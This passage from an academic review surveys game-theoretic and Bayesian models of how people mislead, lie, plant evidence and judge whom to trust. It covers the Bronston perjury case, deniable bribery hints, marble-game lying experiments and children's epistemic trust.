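P(sender chooses x | h) ∝ P(receiver believes h | x)^α

Here α represents the sender's goal as well as her reliability. She favours hints that reveal the truth when α is positive and hints that hide it when α is negative. In the cookie example, when the plate has been finished, a speaker facing a literal listener says "some" one time in three if α is 1 and two times in three if α is −1. A negative α works only if the rules forbid lies. A false statement would reduce the literal listener's belief in the truth to zero, and zero raised to a negative power is infinite, so a sender who was allowed to lie would always do so.

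The receiver infers the sender's goal together with the truth. In simulations, senders mislead a receiver who thinks they are either helpful or careless, and mostly say little to a receiver who is sure they are hiding something. The simulations reproduce the direction of both effects, but Ransom and colleagues did not fit the model to the size of either.

People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Ransom's (2019) doctoral thesis, *What lies behind the data?*, extends this work and had people play the explorer as well. In both roles, one group judged each situation by its context and the hint's content, while a second group was equally cautious in every situation. Senders in the first group misled more, and receivers in that group were easier to mislead. A model of one typical sender who gradually becomes more careful would describe neither group well.

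### What Bronston committed himself to

A speaker can mislead someone with a true statement and later deny having meant what it implied. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) examines an American perjury case in which Samuel Bronston said under oath that he had no Swiss bank accounts. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," he replied. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. A court convicted him of perjury. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, accepting that the answer was misleading but holding that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

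Asher and Lascarides separate two judgments a listener has to make: whether to believe what the speaker has conveyed, and whether the speaker has publicly committed himself to it, so that he could not plausibly deny it later. They call an implicature safe if the listener can rely on that commitment. A safe implicature can still be false, just as an explicit statement can.

Asher and Lascarides's test for safety compares two games. In the small game, Bronston can make the remark about the company or refuse to answer, and the questioner must decide whether the remark puts a "no" on the record. Let p be the probability that Bronston wants to misdirect the questioner. The questioner's payoff for treating the remark as a "no" is −2 if Bronston is misdirecting and 2 if he isn't, so the expected payoff is 2 − 4p. Treating the remark as no answer has a payoff of zero, so the questioner should accept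 the "no" if p is below 1/2. They think it normally is, because witnesses want to seem helpful to a judge and jury.

In the larger game, the witness can also answer with a plain "no". A straightforward witness would often say it and a misdirecting one would avoid it, so Bronston's failure to say it raises p. Suppose p starts at 0.3 and a straightforward witness would say "no" 70 percent of the time. After the evasive reply, p is about 0.59, and the expected payoff of accepting the "no" drops from 0.8 to about −0.35. The implicature was the best interpretation in the small game but not in the larger one, so it isn't safe.

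A cautious listener reverses the usual reasoning about things left unsaid. A trusting listener thinks Bronston would have said "yes" if he had once had an account, whereas the cautious listener thinks he would have said "no" if he had never had one.

The result depends on how often a straightforward witness would say "no" outright. If that happens only half the time, p rises to just 0.46 and the implicature passes the test. The model's payoffs make a straightforward Bronston indifferent between hinting and saying "no", so Asher and Lascarides add the assumption that he would tend to say "no". This is reasonable for a witness under oath but less so in casual conversation, where people often answer indirectly without meaning to mislead.

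If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account", he would have committed himself to the answer "no" and could not plausibly have denied giving it. "Only" excludes other possible account holders, and after that question Bronston himself is the obvious one. Standard RSA cannot express the difference between this answer and the one he gave, because it represents the listener's degree of belief about the facts but has no variable for what the speaker has committed herself to.

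### Offers that can be denied

Deniability also helps speakers who want the listener to understand them perfectly. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker develop an argument they made with Martin Nowak in 2008. A driver stopped by a police officer wants to pay a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. The driver can offer money openly or hint that perhaps they could settle the matter on the spot. The table gives the outcomes.

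| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Ticket | Ticket |
| Open offer | Goes free | Arrest |
| Hint | Goes free | Ticket |

Suppose a ticket costs $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest the equivalent of $5,000. An open offer is worth making only if the driver is more than about 97 percent sure that the officer is corrupt, while a hint is worth making if there is any chance that the officer is corrupt.

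The table assumes that a corrupt officer always understands the hint and that an honest one never makes an arrest over it. The honest officer may understand it just as well, but he would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the driver meant. RSA fits this part of the argument well because its implicatures are not certain. A belief of 17/18 could be enough for an officer who wants the money but too little for a court. The hint's advantage depends heavily on honest officers making no arrests. If they arrested just one hinting driver in 20, a driver would need to be about 62 percent sure that the officer was corrupt before a hint was worthwhile.

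Lee and Pinker extend the argument to everyday requests and advances, where the consequences of a refusal are emotional or social. Deniability must mean something weaker there, since nobody has to prove anything in court. Someone who declines an invitation to look at etchings usually knows it was a sexual advance.

### Does implicature need cooperation?

Bronston and his questioner were not working towards a shared goal, yet almost everyone hears his remark as a "no". Asher and Lascarides argue that Grice's theory cannot explain this. In the theory as they reconstruct it, a listener derives an implicature by assuming that the speaker has adopted the listener's goals. A questioner who already suspects Bronston can't assume that, so he should treat the remark as no more of an answer than "I'm six feet tall." They conclude that the implicature depends on rhetorical cooperativity, which means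 making the kind of reply a cooperative speaker would make, whatever one's real aims. The remark counts as an answer because treating it as one is the most coherent way to connect it to the question.

A defender of Grice could reply that the listener works out what the remark would have meant from a cooperative speaker. Asher and Lascarides object that this doesn't explain how he interprets an uncooperative one. But the calculation seems to help explain that case too. A deceiver who imitates a cooperative speaker relies on the listener to do it, and a suspicious listener can do it to see what the deceiver wants him to think. In RSA terms, he can compute L1's answer without adopting it as his own belief.

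The cookie example suggests that even the appearance of cooperation isn't always necessary. A truthful speaker might openly want the listener to believe that Alex ate all the cookies, whatever the facts. If Alex did, the speaker wants the same thing as a helpful speaker, so she chooses "all" and "some" at the same rates. If Alex left a few, she has to say "some" because "all" would be false. After hearing "some", the listener therefore still believes "not all" with probability 3/4 or 17/18, although he knows that she is not trying to inform him.

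The 2009 article by Franke and colleagues discusses a real case of this kind, a bumper sticker reading "Most Israelis voted for peace". The linguist Mira Ariel denies that "not all" is a conversational implicature here, because it weakens the speaker's argument and the speaker would rather nobody drew it. Franke and colleagues find the inference as reasonable as it would be in cooperative conversation. The calculation supports them, since an advocate who could truthfully have said "all" would have had good reason to. The listener needs a reason to think that the speaker would have made the stronger statement if it were true, and self-interest can provide that reason, as cooperation does. A speaker has to look cooperative to be believed only when her interests favour the weaker statement, as Bronston's did.

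The few experiments with listeners fit this. Franke and colleagues describe two games, by Dulcinati and by Pryslopska, in which people drew fewer implicatures from an uncooperative speaker than from a cooperative one. In Dulcinati's game, they distrusted explicit statements just as much, taking both kinds of message as true about half the time. But the players had to choose a card or a situation, so their choices show what they believed but not what they thought the speaker was suggesting. Asking about both would test whether listeners can recognise an implicature they reject.

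## Lies and lie detection

A speaker willing to lie has many more options than one who misleads only with true statements. But the listener may suspect a lie and refuse to believe her. When each tries to think one step further than the other, the layered reasoning of the standard model can repeat in a cycle without settling.

### Why the reasoning goes in circles

A simpler version of Franke and colleagues' card game would have the speaker name one of two cards as the winner and earn money if the listener picks the losing one. If he believes her, she should lie. If he expects a lie, he should pick the other card, so she should tell the truth. If he expects the truth, he should believe her, which again gives her a reason to lie.

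The softmax rule weakens this cycle but doesn't always stop it. Let t be the probability that the listener trusts the speaker, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. A lie wins with probability t and the truth with probability 1 − t, so the speaker lies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−α(2t − 1))). The listener uses the same rule to decide whether to trust her. If α is below 2, further rounds of reasoning bring both of them closer to choosing at random. If α is 4, a listener who begins by believing everything ends up trusting her about 98 percent of the time after an even number of rounds and about 2 percent after an odd number.

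Now suppose the speaker earns money when the listener picks the winning card. With α still at 4, the listener settles on trusting her about 98 percent of the time, and further layers of reasoning make no difference. The cookie example settles too. With α at 1, each extra layer moves the listener's belief in "some but not all" toward 1 by a smaller step than the last.

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) proved in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* that cooperative RSA always settles in this sense. They add α times the average utility to the entropy of the speaker's choices, a measure of how varied those choices are. This total rises or stays the same whenever the speaker or the listener updates, and it has an upper limit, so it must level off. In the two-card game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their updates don't raise a shared total.

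Communication does not necessarily improve as the reasoning settles. In one simulation by Zaslavsky and colleagues, extra layers raised average utility when α was 1.2 but lowered it when α was 0.9. When they compared standard RSA with people's choices in a reference game, one layer of pragmatic reasoning fit best.

### Mixing shallow and deep thinkers

In 2004, the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a way out of such cycles called the cognitive hierarchy. A zero-step player chooses at random. A one-step player assumes that everyone else is a zero-step player and responds accordingly. A two-step player assumes that some opponents are zero-step players and others one-step, and so on. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose only parameter is its mean.

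If players take 1.5 steps on average, about 22 percent take none, 33 percent take one and 25 percent take two. A two-step player considers only the first two groups, so she expects 40 percent of her opponents to be zero-step players and 60 percent to be one-step players. A three-step player expects 28 percent to take no steps, 41 percent to take one and 31 percent to take two.

The cycle dies out because deep thinkers are rare. Fewer than 2 percent of players take five or more steps of reasoning, so someone who takes ten steps believes almost the same thing about her opponents as someone who takes five, and usually acts the same way. L1 in standard RSA reasons only about S1, rather than about a mixture of reasoning depths.

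### A game with marbles

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, used this hierarchy to model lying. In their game, both players can see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten at random, out of the receiver's sight, and reports how many are red. The receiver either accepts the report or challenges it as a lie. In the main version, the sender earns points for red marbles and the receiver for blue ones. The players score as follows, where r is the number of red marbles the sender reports.

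| | Report accepted | True report challenged | Lie challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | r | r | −5 |
| Receiver | 10 − r | 5 − r | 5 |

Let k be the true number of red marbles, and let a be the receiver's action, which is to accept or to challenge. The value of each action to him is

V_R(a | r) = Σₖ U_R(a; r, k) × P(k | r)

where U_R is his payoff. He works out the probability of each true number by Bayes' rule, as L1 does:

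P(k | r) ∝ P(k) × S(r | k)

P(k) depends on the mix of marbles in the box, and S(r | k) is how often he thinks a sender who drew k would report r. The value of each report to the sender is

V_S(r | k) = Σₐ U_S(r; a, k) × R(a | r)

where R(a | r) is how she thinks he will respond. Both players turn these values into choices with the softmax rule. Unlike the standard RSA speaker, this sender can say false things, and a lie costs her points only if the receiver challenges it.

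The sender and receiver each need a model of the other, so the modeller has to start somewhere. *Strategic behavior in social environments* (Oey, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes a bottom layer in which the receiver challenges half of all reports at random. Each later layer responds to the one before, and the player who makes the actual choice responds to a Poisson-weighted average of all the layers. The model also subtracts a fixed amount from the value of lying and of challenging, because people may dislike doing either.

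### One round, worked through

Suppose the sender has drawn four red marbles. Reporting four earns her four points whether or not the receiver challenges it. Reporting seven earns her seven points if he accepts it and loses her five if he challenges it. If he challenges with probability q, the lie earns her 7 − 12q points on average, which is more than four only if q is below 1/4.

The receiver hears "seven" and can either accept three points or challenge the report. If he challenges, he gets five points if the report is a lie and loses two if it is true. If the report is a lie with probability p, challenging earns 7p − 2 points on average, so he should challenge only if p is above 5/7.

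But Oey and colleagues told participants to win by as many points as possible, which changes both answers. If the receiver accepts a report of seven, he now finishes four points behind. If he challenges it, he finishes ten ahead when the report is a lie and nine behind when it is true, so he should challenge if p is above 5/19, or about 26 percent. The sender can also take more risk. If the receiver would never challenge a report of four, she gains by saying seven as long as q is below 3/7.

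The receiver's threshold for a report r is now 5/(5 + 2r). It falls from 5/9 for a report of two to 1/5 for a report of ten, so he needs less evidence to challenge a claim when he stands to lose more from it.

The probability that a report is a lie also depends on the share of red marbles in the box. Suppose that senders who draw fewer than seven reds claim seven one time in ten, those who draw exactly seven always report it, and those who draw more never report seven. If half the marbles are red, about 41 percent of reports of seven will be lies. The figure is 99 percent if a fifth of the marbles are red and 6 percent if four-fifths are. A receiver who wants the largest difference in points should therefore challenge a report of seven in the first two cases and accept it in the third.

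### What players did

In the first experiment, 212 students at the University of California, San Diego, played 100 rounds online and switched roles every round. They believed they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer program. They saw the scores every five rounds, but never learned whether a particular report was true or whether the opponent had challenged theirs. The marbles in the box were 20, 50 or 80 percent red. For some participants, the sender earned points for blue marbles instead, so she gained by reporting fewer reds.

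Senders lied more often when the truth was bad for them. When senders gained from red marbles, each extra red marble drawn lowered the odds of a lie by about a quarter. When they gained from blue marbles, each extra red marble raised the odds by about 16 percent. The table shows the average lie after a draw of five red marbles, estimated from a line fitted to all the lies, and the report receivers were most likely to accept.

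| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, red pays sender | Average lie, blue pays sender | Most accepted report, red pays sender | Most accepted report, blue pays sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

Senders' lies varied with the contents of the box, and so did the reports that receivers found acceptable. Receivers also considered the sender's interests, and accepted lower numbers when she gained from reporting high ones.

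The averages also suggest that many false reports made little sense as lies. In three of the six groups, the average lie would have earned the sender no more than the truth even if the receiver had believed it. For example, when senders were rewarded for red marbles and the box was 20 percent red, those who had drawn five red marbles gave false reports averaging 4.80. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie because they could not tell what participants intended, so some of those reports were probably mistakes.

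### Simpler explanations

Oey and colleagues compared their model with three simpler accounts of lying. Two assume that people limit their lies for their own sake, for instance to keep seeing themselves as honest. In one, everyone exaggerates slightly, while in the other, some reports are honest and the rest are slightly exaggerated. Both imply that people are about equally tempted to lie whatever they draw, and that the contents of the box don't affect their lies. The experiment contradicted both predictions.

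In the remaining account, the sender considers the payoffs but expects the receiver to challenge at random half the time. If she wants to maximize the difference in points and has no dislike of lying, she should claim ten reds whenever she has drawn three or fewer, and otherwise tell the truth. This account does predict more lying after a bad draw, but like the others, it predicts that the box has no effect.

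The main alternative account of receivers' behaviour was that they used a simple statistical test, challenging any number that was unusually high or low for the box. This account cannot explain why their choices depended on which colour earned the sender a reward.

A different rule, one that ignores the receiver, reproduces the main patterns in the senders' lies. The computer program used this rule 80 percent of the time when it played the sender. It drew a second, imaginary sample from the same box and reported the higher of the two numbers. It therefore lied more often after a low draw and told larger lies when the box held more red marbles. After a draw of five, lies under this rule average about 6.1, 6.6 and 8.1 in the three boxes.

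Each participant saw 50 of the program's reports and could have imitated them. Participants' scores hardly improved over the game, which suggests they learned little, but they could have thought of a similar rule on their own. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence that liars consider what their audience will believe.

The second experiment is much stronger. In it, 258 students played with a box that had a window in one side. The receiver saw only the marbles in the window, while the sender saw all the marbles. The whole box might be 20 percent red, while the part in the window was 80 percent red. The sender would then know that a draw of eight reds was extremely unlikely, but that the receiver would find it quite ordinary.

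Senders based their lies mostly on what the receiver could see. The receiver's view of the box explained about 12 percent of the variation in the size of the lies, while the actual contents explained 0.3 percent. Senders also lied more often when the window made high numbers look plausible. The obvious reason for a sender to use the window is that the receiver is looking through it, even if she does so by drawing her imaginary sample from what it shows.

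What senders knew themselves influenced, to some extent, their estimates of what the receiver believed about the box. Oey and colleagues also acknowledge that switching roles every round may have encouraged participants to think about the other player. That makes it hard to accept their conclusion that people adjust their lies in this way spontaneously.

### Why detection looks so poor

Receivers in the marble game responded fairly sensibly, yet people are generally bad at detecting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that they are right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In much of this research, people try to recognise a liar from facial expressions, pauses and similar signs, which are weak and unreliable. The marble game removes those signs and gives the receiver two better clues, the sender's interests and the contents of the box.

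The two kinds of research also measure different things. Oey and colleagues studied which reports receivers challenged, rather than how often the challenges were correct. A receiver can make good decisions and still be wrong most of the time. In the earlier example with an evenly mixed box, only 41 percent of reports of seven were lies, but challenging all of them was still the best choice for maximizing the difference in points. Skilled liars will also lower a receiver's accuracy by avoiding claims he would find suspicious.

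Players of the marble game know from the start that the other person has a reason to lie, but outside the laboratory people may not think of this. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) summarises Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. According to the theory, most lies are discovered later, through a confession or new evidence. The marble game shows how people judge a claim once they are suspicious, but it cannot show how often they become suspicious.

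### How deep do liars think?

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution. They show that receivers consider the sender's goals and that senders consider the receiver's beliefs. Oey and colleagues conclude that both take at least two steps, but cannot set an upper limit. The usual estimate, an average of 1.5 steps, comes from other games, such as one in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. Oey and colleagues point out that researchers usually adjust the Poisson mean to fit people's behavior without separately checking how deeply people reason.

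An earlier version of the model, in *Designing good deception* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2019), gave the recursion a fixed chance of stopping at each layer. If the average depth is again 1.5, this rule puts 40 percent of players at zero steps and 24 percent at one, compared with 22 and 33 percent under the Poisson rule. Yet the earlier version also predicted that liars would avoid implausible numbers and that receivers would challenge high reports more often, as did a model that was given the computer opponent's strategy. These patterns are too broad to identify a particular distribution of depths.

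The modeler also chooses the bottom layer of the recursion. A one-step liar should always claim ten reds if it expects L0, but has some reason to be careful if it expects random challenges.

### When the liar doesn't know what the audience knows

The sender in the window experiment could see everything the receiver saw, but liars often don't know what the other person has seen. Someone who forgot to buy a friend's favourite drink might say that the shop had run out, without knowing whether the friend had just been there. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke (2024) studied this problem in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, using a game about an oil company that wants to build a pipeline through a park.

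The company and a government surveyor each survey a different third of the park alone, and they survey the last third together. The company then reports how many bear dens it found in its own third. It can build only if the reported total for the park is below two and the surveyor does not catch it lying. Bears may also leave tracks anywhere in the park, and a track proves that there is at least one den somewhere.

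Suppose the company has found one den, and the shared third contains a track but no den. If the surveyor's own third is empty, he will know that the company is lying when it reports zero dens, because the track must have come from a den in the company's third. If he has found a den, the lie is believable, and it is useful to the company because the truth would bring the total to two.

In Tan and colleagues' model, the company infers what the surveyor may have found and averages over the possibilities. The surveyor accepts a report with the probability he assigns to it, given what he has seen. He doesn't consider the company's motives, so this model has fewer layers than the one for the marble game.

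One hundred people in the United States played the role of the company in 32 situations. The model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.90. A version that left out the surveyor's private knowledge did almost as well, at 0.87, but the full model fit 80 of the 100 participants better. Both models needed a penalty for lying, because most participants told the truth when the company could not win whatever it said. The full model's estimate of that penalty implies that a lie was worth telling only if it raised the chance of winning by at least 34 percentage points.

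The small advantage of the full model is not good evidence that participants thought about the surveyor's mind. The two models differed most when the company had found one den and the shared third had none. The simpler model predicts honesty here, because one den is below the limit, but participants were often willing to report zero. They had a reason to do so if they thought the surveyor's third might contain another den, which would count towards the total. This reasoning only requires thinking about the park. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a version in which the surveyor sees double and is wrong about what is there. Participants' responses to the number of tracks also didn't match the full model's predictions.

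### Planted evidence

People can also deceive through the traces they leave. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a shared flat in which one of two suspects takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back to his room. A detective sees where the crumbs fell and has to say who took the snack.

Their model has two levels of suspect and two of detective. A naive suspect takes the shortest route, and a naive detective assumes that both suspects would do so. A sophisticated suspect weighs the length of the route against the chance that a naive detective would accuse him, so he may walk towards the other suspect's room to leave crumbs there. A sophisticated detective allows for this strategy.

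In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes on floor plans. Half had to fetch a snack, and the others had to steal one without leaving obvious evidence. Both groups took similar routes to the fridge, but the thieves' return routes were about two tiles longer on average. The model correctly predicted that the thieves would take a detour, but the detour it predicted was about twice as long as the real one.

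Another 100 people played the detective. Those who knew that the thief might be trying to mislead them gave answers about 10 points closer to the midpoint of a scale running from certainty about one suspect to certainty about the other. The recursive model predicts this, but two simpler models fitted about as well or better. One assumes that suspects wander at random, and the other uses only the distances from each suspect to the fridge and to the crumbs. The table shows their scores on AIC, which is similar to WAIC, and lower scores are again better.

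| Model of the detective | Detectives told of a snack | Detectives told of a deceptive thief |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reasoning | 206.2 | 203.0 |
| Random routes | 200.9 | 203.2 |
| Distances only | 207.2 | 184.9 |

Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deception but may struggle to reason about other people's deceptive plans. This fits the task, since the detective needs one more layer of reasoning than the thief. But detectives can also be right to be less certain when the thief chooses where to leave crumbs, because the crumbs are then worse evidence. We cannot tell from the experiment whether detectives worked this out or just became more cautious after hearing that someone might be trying to fool them.

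Similar doubts apply to the receivers in the marble game. They might have followed a rule such as "challenge any number that is both unusual and good for the sender", which uses the box and the payoffs but does not require imagining the sender's reasoning. Oey and colleagues' alternative model was a statistical test that used only the box. The evidence for recursive reasoning is therefore stronger for liars than for the people trying to catch them.

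### Lies that the hearer cannot follow

A lie can fail because it is too complicated for the hearer. Top and colleagues study this with epistemic logic, a formal system that represents what people know and believe by the situations each considers possible. They measure depth of reasoning by the number of times someone must switch from one person's point of view to another's. A hearer of order zero can think about the world but not about anyone else's beliefs.

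Suppose that Amy knows the shop is open and Ben doesn't know whether it is. She lies to him by saying "I don't believe it's open." To understand this, Ben has to reason about Amy's beliefs. If he is of order zero, he can't, so in the main example that Top and colleagues work through, he ignores the statement. The lie fails because he still doesn't know whether the shop is open.

In another of their examples, with a truthful statement, hearers instead drop the parts about belief that they cannot process and keep the rest. If Ben did this when Amy falsely said "I believe the shop is shut", he would be left with "the shop is shut" and be deceived. Limited depth could thus protect a hearer or make him more vulnerable. The logic allows either rule, and only experiments could show which better describes real people.

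Top and colleagues drew on behavioral research when designing the logic and proved that its rules of inference are sound and complete, but they did not test it against data on lying. The logic has no probabilities or payoffs, so it can represent how a lie changes the hearer's beliefs but cannot predict when someone will choose to lie.

### Finding the truth in a lie

A listener who is sure that a statement is false may still learn from it. In *Inferring truth from lies*, an early report of work that they published in full in 2024, Oey and Vul (2022) asked people to play a judge who estimated how many marbles a sender had drawn. The sender wanted the estimate to be too high or too low, and could change the number she showed by clicking on marbles. Larger lies took more effort, and the effort grew faster in some conditions than in others. Judges considered both which way the sender wanted to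 mislead them and how much effort her lies took. According to Oey, the judges could correct for the bias in the lies, but their estimates became less precise.

Letters of recommendation, one of Oey's examples, work in a similar way. With invented numbers, suppose a writer values each extra point in the reader's opinion of her candidate at 4, and exaggerating by x points carries a penalty of x² in effort and reputation. The second point of exaggeration adds 3 to the penalty and the third would add 5, so she exaggerates by two. A reader who knows this subtracts two points from every letter. The writer has no reason to respond by exaggerating further, since a third point would still add more to the penalty than she gained from it. A candidate who deserves a seven gets a nine in the letter, and the reader correctly takes this to mean seven.

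The writer and the reader want different things, but their reasoning settles after a single correction. In the two-card game, the players' reasoning keeps cycling because lying carries no penalty. Oey's simulations of such exchanges also settle, and the listeners' estimates are accurate on average but less precise than they would be if the messages were honest. If writers differ in how much they exaggerate, we would expect some loss of precision, because no single correction can be right for all of them.

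Because of this correction, if an honest writer gives the same candidate a seven, the reader will take it to mean five. To be understood correctly, she has to write nine like everyone else. Her letter is then literally false, but it isn't a lie in the usual sense, because she is trying to inform the reader accurately.

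## Listeners who infer the speaker's motive

A reader who knows how much a referee exaggerates can correct for it. Usually he has to guess, because a generous referee and an honest one may write the same letter. From the same words he then has to infer both what the candidate is like and what kind of referee he is dealing with. RSA modellers call the second unknown the speaker's type, t, which can stand for her motive, her knowledge or both. The listener infers the state and the type together:

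L1(s, t | u) ∝ P(s) × P(t) × S1(u | s, t)

P(s) and P(t) are the listener's prior beliefs about the state of the world and the speaker's type, which this version treats as independent. S1(u | s, t) is the probability that a speaker of type t would say u in state s. The listener sums the joint probabilities over all types to find the probability of a state, and over all states to find the probability of a type.

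The persuasion weight β can serve as the speaker's type. Barnett and colleagues mostly assume that the listener knows β, but note that he could have a prior over it instead. Treating a motive as a fixed trait is a simplification, though some research on lying supports it. Top and colleagues report that some people tell the truth whatever the payoff, and others lie regardless.

### One message, two unknowns

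Suppose that half the products in a market are good and half are bad. Of the people who describe them, 80 percent are honest and 20 percent are sellers who always say "good". The table shows how often each combination of product and speaker occurs and what the speaker says.

| Speaker and goods | Probability | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, good | 0.4 | "Good" |
| Honest, bad | 0.4 | "Bad" |
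| Seller, good | 0.1 | "Good" |
| Seller, bad | 0.1 | "Good" |

A buyer hears "good" with probability 0.6. The probability that he hears "good" and the goods are good is 0.5, so his belief that they are good rises from 0.5 to 0.83 (0.5/0.6). The probability that he hears "good" and the speaker is honest is 0.4, so his belief that she is honest falls from 0.8 to 0.67 (0.4/0.6). If he hears "bad", he can be certain that the goods are bad and the speaker is honest, because a speaker who only wanted to sell would never say it.

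Suppose that the speaker has no agenda but gets it wrong 20 percent of the time, whatever the truth. "Good" and "bad" are then equally trustworthy, and each is right with probability 0.8. Error therefore makes a listener doubt both messages equally, whereas a motive makes a listener doubt mainly the message that serves the speaker. The comparison slightly favors the sellers, whose false statements make up only 10 percent of all statements because half of what they praise is good. If the careless speaker also erred only 10 percent of the time, each word would be right with probability 0.9.

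The buyer's conclusions depend heavily on what he believed beforehand. If he thinks that only a tenth of such goods are good, hearing "good" raises his probability that these ones are good to just 0.36 and lowers his probability that the speaker is honest to 0.29. If he thinks that nine-tenths are good, the same word barely changes his belief in her honesty, which ends at 0.78. He cannot tell from a single message whether the goods are surprisingly good or the speaker is a seller. Two people who disagree about the facts can therefore hear the same statement and end up disagreeing about the speaker too.

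### Why deception needs uncertainty

A speaker who always says the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one if the listener knows she is doing it, because he can reverse everything she says. A known seller can't mislead a buyer either, since her "good" leaves his belief at 0.5. She can mislead him only when he thinks she might be honest. If a proportion h of speakers are honest, the buyer's belief after hearing "good" is 1/(2 − h), so sellers do better when more speakers are honest. The sellers also make honest speakers less credible. When h = 0.8, a buyer who hears a truthful "good" believes it with probability 0.83 instead of 1.

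In a market split evenly between honest sellers and consistent liars, a buyer who hears a seller call her goods "good" still gives even odds that they are good and even odds that she is honest. But he now knows that either the goods are good and she is honest, or they are bad and she is a liar. If he then inspects the goods, he will know which type she is and can work out the truth from everything she says afterward.

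### What repetition and checking add

In the market with 20 percent sellers, suppose one speaker describes several items and calls them all good. A seller would always do this, but an honest speaker would do it less often the more items there are. As the number of items grows, the buyer therefore becomes less confident that she is honest and that each item is good, including those she described earlier.

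| Items she has called good | Belief that she is honest | Belief that any one item is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

If she then calls a sixth item bad, he will know that she is honest and that the other five are good after all. He learns nothing more if she repeats "good" about the same item, because both types would repeat it.

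If the buyer checks an item the speaker praised and finds that it is bad, he knows she is a seller. If he finds that it is good, his belief in her honesty only returns to its starting value of 0.8, because a seller would also have praised a good item. In this example, the speaker earns trust only by saying something against her interest, even if her other statements are true.

If buyers take "bad" as proof of honesty, a seller could call one cheap item bad to gain credibility for the expensive ones. If enough sellers did so, "bad" would no longer prove honesty, and the buyer's model would need to include a type of seller who sacrifices one sale to help make others.

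### How children decide whom to trust

*Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) used this kind of joint inference to explain how young children learn words from other people. In its model, an informant either knows the right label for an object or guesses at random, and either wants to help the child or to mislead him. She chooses labels by the same rule as the sender in Ransom and colleagues' treasure-map model. If she wants to help, she favours labels that will lead the child to share her belief, and if she wants to mislead, she favours labels that will not. The child infers the right label, her knowledge and her intention together. When he already knows the label, he can use her answer to infer her knowledge and intention.

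Shafto and colleagues applied the model to other researchers' published experiments. In one, four-year-olds heard two people name familiar objects and then chose whom to ask about a new one. They strongly preferred the more accurate person if she had always been right and the other always wrong. They showed hardly any preference if she had been right three times in four and the other one time in four. In another experiment, children preferred to ask their own teacher rather than a stranger until the teacher misnamed familiar objects and the stranger named them correctly. Children also sided with a majority against a lone dissenter. The model explains this as well, since people who are guessing would seldom choose the same label unless they had agreed on it in advance.

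Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber ran the experiment that bears most directly on motive. A puppet looked under two cups, so the child could see that it knew where a sweet was, and then pointed to one of them. Before any warning, four-year-olds always chose the cup it pointed to. After an experimenter told them that the puppet was a "big liar", they chose the other cup about 77 percent of the time, which is the right response to a consistent liar. Three-year-olds kept choosing the cup the puppet pointed to.

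The model's predictions correlated with the four-year-olds' choices at 0.82 when it assumed a mild expectation, 0.6, that people are helpful. For the three-year-olds, the best-fitting expectation was 0.9. Shafto and colleagues therefore suggest that younger children reason in the same way but start out more trusting, so one warning does not change their minds. This is plausible, but the result isn't independent evidence for it. The researchers had also raised the strength of the three-year-olds' expectations before fitting the 0.9, and they acknowledge that three-year-olds may simply not have understood the word "liar". They mention some separate support from an experiment in which three-year-olds, unlike four-year-olds, did not prefer an accurate informant to one who had named nothing.

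A speaker's record of mistakes can also help a listener distinguish malice from ignorance. Someone guessing between two cups is wrong half the time, so a liar who knows the answer and always points to the wrong cup is 32 times as likely as a guesser to give five wrong answers in a row. With four options, a guesser is wrong three times in four, and the liar is only about 4 times as likely to produce the same record.

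### Advice from people who stand to gain

Adults often know what an adviser stands to gain but not how much she cares about them. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, modelled an adviser who weighs her own reward from the listener's action, R_S, against his reward, R_L:

R_joint = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

The benevolence parameter, λ, is 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener and 0 for one who cares only about herself. The speaker predicts how a trusting listener would act on each possible recommendation, then chooses one by applying the softmax rule to the resulting rewards. The actual listener infers from her recommendation how good the option is. Unlike the standard RSA speaker, she cares about the listener's beliefs only because they affect his actions.

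In an invented example, a credit card is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to the listener, and the alternative is worth 0.5. The adviser recommends one or the other, the trusting listener does as she says, and the softmax parameter is 4. If she weights both parties' payoffs equally and earns no bonus, a recommendation of the card raises the listener's belief that it is the better choice from 0.5 to 0.73. If she earns a bonus worth 1 for recommending the card, his belief rises only to 0.57, because the bonus could have led her to recommend even a bad card. If she instead puts a weight of λ = 0.9 on his payoff, the bonus reduces his resulting belief only from 0.86 to 0.82.

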